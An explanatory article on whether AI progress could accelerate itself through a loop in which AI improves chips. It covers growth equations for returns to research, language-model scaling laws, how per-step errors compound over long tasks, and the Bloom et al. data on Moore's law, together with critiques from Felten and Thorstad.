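# Diminishing returns in computing power and chips as a test of whether AI progress can accelerate itself

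## When does progress that feeds on itself speed up, and when does it slow down?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on chips and training methods, both of which AI can help improve. If better chips allow more or better AI systems, and those systems design still better chips, progress feeds on itself. It may still slow down, because each improvement in a technology tends to make the next one harder to find, a pattern economists call diminishing returns to research. The extra research that AI supplies may not be enough to make up for this.

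### Compute, chips and algorithms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training with more compute generally produces a more capable model. After training, a developer can use more compute to run more copies of the model or to let each copy work longer on a problem.

The chips that supply compute improve through advances in process and architecture. The process is the manufacturing technology that determines how small, cheap and efficient a chip's transistors are. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The industry calls each generation of process a node. The architecture is how designers arrange and use the transistors, including the number formats they choose and the circuits they specialize for one kind of arithmetic. Advances in either can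 raise hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys. Moore's law, the most famous record of this progress, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute that a model needs to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles when a new method halves the compute. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

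Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) stress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a better algorithm can go into the next AI system almost at once, while a better chip usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. The chip technology loop, in which AI does chip research and better chips then run more or better AI, is therefore slow. Engineers have long designed chips with software that runs on earlier chips, which is a weak form of this loop, but AI doing the engineers' own part of the work would be new.

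### From Good's claim to a question about returns

The classic argument that such a loop must run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

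Good's argument requires each machine to design a better one, an assumption he left implicit. He also gave no reason to think that later improvements would be as large or as quick as the first. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor takes two years to design one that is another 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving while the time keeps doubling. Machines would go on designing better machines forever, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first.

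Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the claim as a question of how much additional thinking AI systems get back when they put their thinking into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He called these returns on cognitive reinvestment the key issue. He compared them to a simpler case, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons, on average, result from each neutron. If the number is below one, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky sketched three matching futures for AI, which he named fizzle, combustion and explosion, but held that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to calculate the returns as Fermi had calculated the neutron number.

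Yudkowsky also offered a thought experiment about chips. In it, computing speeds double every 18 months while human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, do the research. If the engineers instead ran on the chips they design, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the infinite series would finish after 36 months in total. He did not trust that number, but he defended the looser conclusion that chips should improve substantially faster once the researchers speed up along with them.

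Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described a version in 1985. Ord also raises an important objection, which is that sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour. The 18-month doubling time comes from an industry that kept adding researchers, and with a constant staff the doublings would have taken longer and longer. When the engineers in the thought experiment double their speed, some of that gain, perhaps all of it, only supplies the additional effort that the next doubling would have required anyway.

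### The law of motion

To find out how much is left over, one needs an equation that keeps the growth of effort apart from the growth of difficulty. The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard one in 1995, for the productivity of whole economies. Researchers have since applied it to single technologies, computing hardware among them, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. It reads:

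dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the price-performance of the best chips on sale, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. R is research effort, the total input of people, AI labour and equipment, adjusted for quality and price. The constant k only sets the units.

The parallelization exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when researchers put in more effort at once. Doubling the speed takes twice the effort if λ = 1, but four times the effort if λ = 0.5. λ is below 1 when teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes."

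The difficulty exponent β governs how fast further improvement gets harder as the technology advances, an effect that economists call fishing out, after a pond from which the easy catches have gone. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed research staff delivers the same percentage improvement every year. Any β above zero means diminishing returns. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve. Chips have a β well above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that stable growth has taken ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

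All this depends on the scale used to measure A. Ord points out that a chess program's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, so the same history of progress looks linear in Elo and exponential in the odds. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the law fits a scale on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing A. Another reason to use price-performance for chips is that it determines how many copies of an AI a given budget can run, which is the quantity that feeds back into the loop.

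The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. It has a simple meaning when growth is steady. Suppose A and R both grow exponentially, at constant rates g_A and g_R. The growth rate of A is then constant, so the right-hand side of the last equation must be constant as well, and that happens only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates:

λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

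So r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a technology doubles every two years while the effort behind it doubles every four, r is 2. Under steady growth, cumulative effort (the sum of all research so far) grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

Moore's law alone gives only the numerator of that fraction, which is why people can cite it on both sides. Yudkowsky argued that any regular curve of difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also imply, falsely, that human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress in chips. This would be right if the number of engineers had stayed the same. It fails with a growing workforce, because chips could have improved exponentially with r at one half, as long as research effort doubled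 twice for every doubling of the chips. Yudkowsky knew that Intel's research investment had grown exponentially, and added that computing power had doubled faster than the investment. That comparison matters most because it would put r above 1.

### The threshold

Now close the loop. Let AI do all the research, and let the budget for the chips it runs on stay fixed. When price-performance doubles, the same money runs twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to the technology: R = c · A, for some constant c. Putting this into the law of motion gives

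growth rate of A = k · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as the technology improves. The rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

Chan and colleagues derive the same threshold for algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues reach it by way of elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in one input while the others stay fixed. A one percent rise in A changes dA/dt by 1 − β percent directly and by another λ percent through the research that the better technology makes possible. When the two add up to more than 1, the result is what they call self-sustaining acceleration: growth whose rate rises as the technology improves, although inputs from outside the loop stay fixed. (Ord uses the letter r for that sum, 1 + λ − β,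 and it passes 1 under exactly the same condition.)

Three cases show how much the pace of progress depends on β. In each, λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes two years. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, research effort fixed | The same, research effort rising with A | Shape of growth with the loop |
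|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | slowing |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same | exponential |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times | 0.57 times | faster than exponential |

At β = 2, five successive doublings take 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years, or 62 years in total. The technology gains the same absolute amount every year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of its current level. The feedback loop helps, since without it each doubling would take four times as long as the last rather than twice as long, but it does not help enough to keep the doublings from slowing down.

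At β = 1, AI adds research effort exactly as fast as the problems get harder, so five doublings take 10 years and the next five take 10 more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once suggested something close to this to Yudkowsky, saying that chip-making might get harder at the same rate as machine intelligence got better at it, which would keep Moore's law at its familiar pace. Yudkowsky asked why the two rates should match, and nothing in the equation makes them. Growth in a closed loop stays exponential only if the exponents balance exactly, and a small change in either one makes progress speed up or slow down.

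At β = 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.57 times as long as the last. Five doublings take about 4.4 years, and infinitely many would take only 4.7 years, or 2.35 times as long as the first. Yudkowsky's figure of 36 months comes from the even more extreme case of β = 0, in which there is no fishing out.

Returns to research diminish in all three cases. In the fixed-effort column, which leaves out the feedback loop, every doubling takes longer than the one before, even at β = 0.2. A record of chips getting harder to improve therefore shows only that β is above zero. Ruling out acceleration would require showing that β is above λ, which is a much stronger claim.

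The step from better chips to proportionally more research is questionable. It treats progress as a growing number of equally able researchers, which Ord says describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. Better AI might contribute more than greater numbers would, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. In that case, the true threshold is lower. It would also be lower if the research budget grew. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research, and finds that its strength adds to that of the technological loop. However, the derivation also assumes that AI does the entire job and that nothing else runs short. These are large assumptions for an industry that has to build and test what it invents, and the threshold would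 be higher if either were wrong.

### Acceleration without infinity

Taken literally, the equation with β = 0.2 gives infinitely good chips after 4.7 years, which no physical system can achieve. Some research problems can't be solved until others are, hardware can run only so fast, and physical limits on chips will eventually push r below 1. The equation can still describe the years before these limits take hold.

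Ord shows that a high r is not enough to produce infinite growth in finite time. The generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, must also keep shrinking toward zero. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the technology stays finite however large the gains are. Chips would reach this minimum early. On the schedule above, the tenth doubling would have to take about five days, which is too short to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a long time. Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through phases: growth at the human pace, then a rising growth rate as AI shortens the loop, then a steady but much faster exponential, and finally a plateau.

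Writers define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as infinite capability in finite time, and they treat self-sustaining acceleration as a separate, weaker condition. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic speed-up that squeezes years of advances into months or less, which doesn't require capability to become infinite.

Their worked example for algorithms shows how much a modest margin over the threshold could speed up progress. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research, and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the last, and progress runs ten times faster after about 17 months, provided that AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. The margin is uncertain, however, because the plausible range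 for r extends below 1 for two of the three subfields. It also depends on a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. This is the opposite of stepping on toes, and Ord's statement of the law does not allow it. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 lowers r to 0.99, and progress no longer accelerates. But a new fit with λ fixed at 1 would probably change β as well, so 0.99 is no better an estimate than the original.

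## How much does each tenfold increase in computing power improve an AI model?

The chip technology loop improves AI by supplying more compute, so its strength depends partly on how much a model improves with additional compute. Researchers have measured this for language models since 2020 with scaling-law experiments. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure how well each one predicts new text, and fit a curve to the results. A developer can then extend the curve to estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

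The usual measure of a language model's performance is its loss, and lower is better. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the actual next token a probability of q, its loss on that token is −ln q, and its overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero, because text isn't fully predictable. The part of the loss above the lowest possible loss is called the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

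### The fits of 2020 and 2022

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Loss followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by the same factor, 10^(−0.050) or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. Their formula had no floor, but they noted that the curve would have to flatten before loss reached zero.

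Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and put the floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor. The term A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited training. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. (The A and β here have nothing to do with those of the growth model.)

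The results from Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, making it 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they had to be. To test the new advice, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, an older model four times its size, and performed better on a large range of tasks.

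The formula contains no compute, but one can derive the effect of compute from it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a 1 percent larger model leaves room for 1 percent less text. The larger model lowers the size term by α percent and the smaller amount of text raises the data term by β percent. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

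The two terms therefore keep the same proportion to each other at every budget, and N^α has to grow exactly as fast as D^β. Since N times D grows in proportion to C, it follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Putting that back into the size term gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the 2022 exponents of about 0.34 and 0.28, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, a cut of 30 percent. Returns diminish steeply, since halving reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute and halving it again takes another 90 times, or 8,100 times in all.

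There was a mistake in this fit, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published figure, and found that the 2022 formula did not describe them well. It also implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. One of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed the main cause. The fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so it stopped too early. The same fault had produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit is a bit more optimistic about compute:

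| | 2022 fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Compute exponent | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30 percent | 34 percent |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | about 90 times | about 49 times |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Nobody observes the floor directly, and the bottom row shows that a small change in its estimate has a large effect on how much loss a good model still has left to remove. The floor can also make returns to compute look tiny. On the corrected fit, Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.97, and ten times the compute would lower it by only 0.05, or less than 3 percent. Most of the remaining 1.92 is unpredictability in the text itself, which no model could remove.

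### What later work adds

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on splitting compute between model size and training text holds up under changes to the original analysis. Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well as a whole, but that when it is fitted to small training runs, its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly extrapolates with smaller errors. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that ordinary choices about how to train, measure and fit can lead to significantly different conclusions. An exponent between 0.15 and 0.18 therefore reasonably summarizes the effect of ten or a hundred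 times the compute, but it's an unreliable basis for claims about a millionfold increase.

These curves also hold training methods fixed, although in practice the methods change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

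Predicting text is now only the first stage of training. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out how this stage scales. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at unseen math problems that succeed, and found that an S-shaped curve fit it better than a power law:

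share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

The possible gain is the distance from the starting pass rate to a ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of that gain has been achieved, and s sets how steep the curve is. Fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one long run, the formula closely predicted the next 50,000. Once compute C is much larger than C_mid, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−s), a power law like the one for reducible loss.

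Some ceiling is inevitable, because a pass rate can't go above 100 percent. The height of the ceiling in the formula depends on the method and the model. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model matched a smaller one's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to an updated survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Returns diminish quickly when more compute goes into a single recipe, but researchers have so far kept finding recipes with higher ceilings.

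### Are small gains in loss small gains in ability?

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on predicting text, which loss measures, is key to understanding AI progress as a whole, because most other methods make use of intelligence that this training has already produced. OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That last model's loss is only 23 percent lower than GPT-3.5's, and it would be hard to guess from the two figures alone how much more it can do. Loss doesn't account for all of the difference, since the newer models also had far more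 reinforcement learning and reason at length before they answer.

One reason is that long tasks multiply small differences. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The more accurate model would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, yet it can complete tasks ten times as long. When accuracy is close to 100 percent, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

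*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to a trend found by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities. METR had found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. The paper shows that such a trend requires only ever smaller gains in accuracy per step. Going from 16 steps to 32 requires raising accuracy from 95.8 to 97.9 percent, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 requires raising it only from 99.93 to 99.97 percent. On short tests, this would look like stagnation. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to argue the opposite, that models which write one token at a time are "doomed" because their errors compound. Both conclusions follow from p^t, and which one matters depends on how fast the error rate falls.

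If we assume that a model's error rate per step falls in proportion to its reducible loss, ten times the compute lengthens the tasks it can do by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, and doubling their length takes 49 to 90 times the compute. Task length therefore also has diminishing returns to compute, but it has no upper limit. If compute grows by a steady percentage each year, so does task length, while loss falls ever more slowly toward E.

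### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a long task. They wanted it to require no knowledge or planning, so that only reliability would matter. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

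All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a single-step test would have shown almost no benefit from size. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate for much longer, but even the best fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean getting about 95.5 percent of turns right, well below its first-turn score. Its accuracy must therefore have dropped, contrary to the formula's assumption that accuracy stays constant.

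To find out why, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

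Reasoning also made an enormous difference when a model had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one per 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 1,900. That is the difference between 99.99 and 99.95 percent, which few ordinary benchmarks could detect. (These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.)

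The experiment is good evidence that tiny differences per step can become large ones over a long task, but weaker evidence about how much extra compute improves a model. Sinha and colleagues thought the gains from model size did not seem to diminish, but they had only three or four sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law to them. The largest gains came from reasoning, which combines a different kind of training with extra compute when the model is used. They also say that success on their task is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. Real work offers more ways to go wrong, but also chances to notice and fix a mistake, which the formula rules out.

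### The case that returns to scale fade

The same scaling law can support a much more pessimistic reading. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both equally. The paper uses the formula L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7, which has almost the same exponent as the 2022 fit.

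The leader pulls ahead at first. The gap in loss then narrows, because the leader is already close to the lowest achievable loss and the meek developer is catching up without spending more. Under the paper's default assumptions, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. The gap rises and falls in a similar way when loss is converted into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The paper concludes that even an exponentially growing advantage in spending will eventually give little advantage in capability.

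Their data only partly fit this. The best models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have been catching up with the best models at any price, but a comparison of models of a fixed size with the leading models was inconclusive.

The conclusion also depends on measuring the lead as a difference in loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' equations, the ratio of the meek developer's reducible loss to the leader's grows by about 22 percent a year indefinitely. If errors per step were proportional to reducible loss, the leader's models could complete tasks seven times as long as the meek developer's could after ten years, even though the two losses would be almost identical. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, and they concede that tiny differences in loss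 may correspond to large differences in capability, especially in competition. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system can go beyond imitating human text.

Even if they are right, a narrowing gap between two developers is little evidence of how fast either is improving. In their model, the meek developer catches up because chips and algorithms keep improving exponentially. The dispute is about whether that exponential improvement will continue or speed up.

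### Felten's chess argument and the choice of scale

In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten used diminishing returns to argue against an intelligence explosion. For more than 30 years, computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, but the Elo rating of the best chess programs had risen only linearly. Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were like chess, so that exponential growth in a designer's intelligence brought only linear growth in its skill at design.

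In that case the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T · log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth. Between year 100 and year 200, it would grow by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth. This is close to the case in the growth model with a difficulty exponent of 2 and an r of 0.5, where the feedback loop adds about the same absolute amount every year. Felten found it very plausible that machine design is like this, though he did not claim to know, and he placed the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

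Thorstad similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. Part of the evidence is a 2022 finding by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

An obvious objection is that "linear" depends on the unit, as Ord's comparison of Elo with the odds of winning shows. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year, roughly the historical pace, improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, by rescaling it. He preferred Elo because chess officials had long used evenly spaced Elo classes to rank human players. A reader replied that players can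 only be ordered from worse to better, and that any number attached to that order is arbitrary. Felten granted that this might be true of chess, but argued that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognizing images.

Error rates also give different measures of improvement depending on what one counts. Going from 1 percent errors to 0.1 percent is a gain of less than a point in accuracy, a tenfold fall in errors, or a tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete. General indexes of ability have the same problem. On the index of the research organization Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026. The zero point of that scale is a convention, so it makes no sense to call the newer model 6 percent more capable. Felten's premise that skill at design grows as the logarithm of intelligence therefore has no definite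 meaning until someone defines a unit for each.

### How much research a better model does

The law of motion for the feedback loop takes research effort as an input. We can therefore measure a new model's improvement by how many copies of an old model it would take to match the research that one copy of the new model does in a year. This number is the same whether we score the models in Elo, odds or loss.

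How steeply the returns in loss diminish may also matter less than it seems. The threshold of r = 1 already assumes that better chips only add copies of an equally able model, so a weak scaling law doesn't change it. A weak law reduces only the gains from spending the new compute on training and running a better model instead.

The corrected fit gives a rough idea of how the two options compare. With ten times the compute, the best size for a model is about 3.3 times larger, and the cost of running it per token rises roughly in proportion. Ten times the chips can therefore run ten times as many copies of the old model, or about three times as many of the new one. To be the better choice, each new copy has to do more than 3.3 times as much research. (Developers can lower this bar. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they often train a small model on far more text than the formula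 recommends, because it is then cheap to run.)

Whether a copy of the new model is worth the extra computing power it uses depends heavily on the length of the tasks. Suppose the old model makes an error in 1 percent of steps, and that errors again fall in line with reducible loss, to 0.66 percent. On a task of 100 steps where any error causes failure, the success rate rises from 37 to 51 percent. Running more copies of the old model is then better, provided someone can tell which attempts succeeded. On a task of 1,000 steps, the success rate rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 780. This thirtyfold gain, from the same modest improvement in loss, easily justifies the new model's extra computing power. If chip research contains many tasks this long, better chips would raise research effort by more than they raise the number of copies, and progress could accelerate even with an r somewhat below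 1.

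## How much more research has each doubling of chip performance required?

For the chip technology loop to accelerate, research on chips must have an r above 1, meaning that the technology doubles more than once each time research effort doubles. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The same data give an r of about 5, although people often quote the 18-fold increase as a sign that progress in chips is running out.

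### How the study measured research and progress

The four economists tested a common assumption in growth theory, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Moore's law was their leading example. They measured research output by the number of transistors on a computer's central processor, which they assumed doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. This is equivalent to 35 percent growth a year, compounded continuously.

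Research effort took more work to measure. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also research many other things, so the economists used each one's patents to estimate how much of its spending went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. Spending of $10 million in a year when these graduates earned $10,000 on average counts as 1,000 researchers.

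Dividing by wages removes the part of spending growth that only reflects higher salaries. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided that companies pay them less. The result also includes spending on equipment and materials, converted into the number of people the same money could have hired, so it is not a head count.

Effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts is assumed to have stayed the same. Research productivity, which the economists define as percentage growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

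### From an 18-fold rise to an r of about 5

At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. An 18-fold rise in effort is only about 4.2 doublings, since 2^4.2 is about 18. Dividing one by the other gives

r ≈ 21 / 4.2 ≈ 5

Dividing the growth rates, 35 percent by 6.8 percent, also gives about 5. Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress (λ = 1), which makes the difficulty exponent β about 0.2. As a check, they also tried λ = 0.75. This lowers the estimated fall in productivity from 6.8 to 5.1 percent a year, so β drops to about 0.15 and r remains about 5.

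Few other technologies come close to such a low β:

| Field | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 6.8 percent | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy as a whole | 5.3 percent | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 6.2 to 9.9 percent | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4 to 7.3 percent | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.3 to 6.1 percent | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

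The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting agricultural research. Bloom and colleagues call the β for semiconductors the smallest in their study, although one of their two values of β for cotton is negative, which would mean that cotton research got easier.

Research productivity fell about as fast in chips as in corn, but chips improved much faster. Transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year, while corn yields grew by only about 1.4 percent, so corn research became much harder after modest progress. Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid fall in chip research productivity to how quickly the industry expanded its research. They suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make this research worthwhile despite its falling productivity.

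### Why the same data support opposite conclusions

Thorstad uses the 18-fold fall to argue against an intelligence explosion. If good ideas become harder to find, he argues, self-improving machines will face the same difficulty as human engineers, because it comes from the problem itself. He adds that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. In a 2026 paper on automating AI research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use the same study as evidence that chip research clears the threshold for acceleration.

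Both sides accept that output per researcher fell, but they disagree about what to compare the fall with. Thorstad compares a researcher in 2014 with one in 1971 and finds that research got 18 times harder. Whether AI progress can accelerate itself depends on whether better chips would make it possible to run more additional AI researchers than the next improvements require. Historically, the research effort needed to maintain the industry's pace doubled with about every five doublings of transistor count. If price-performance also doubled five times over that period, the same budget could run 32 times as many AI researchers.

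This gap widens with each doubling. With β at 0.2, the percentage gain per researcher falls to one sixteenth of its starting value after 20 doublings. But a fixed budget would by then run about a million times as many researchers, so progress would be some 65,000 times faster if the equation still held. It probably would not hold that far, and Thorstad's case is much stronger if β rises as chips approach physical limits. The 43-year average counts against him, but it can't show whether β will rise.

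Two critiques argued that Bloom and colleagues had made progress look too slow. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* pointed out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense, and said it was odd to be surprised that the next doubling would take 25 times as many researchers as the first. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculated that if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, each researcher in 2014 was about 64,000 times as productive as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their question was whether exponential growth had become harder to achieve.

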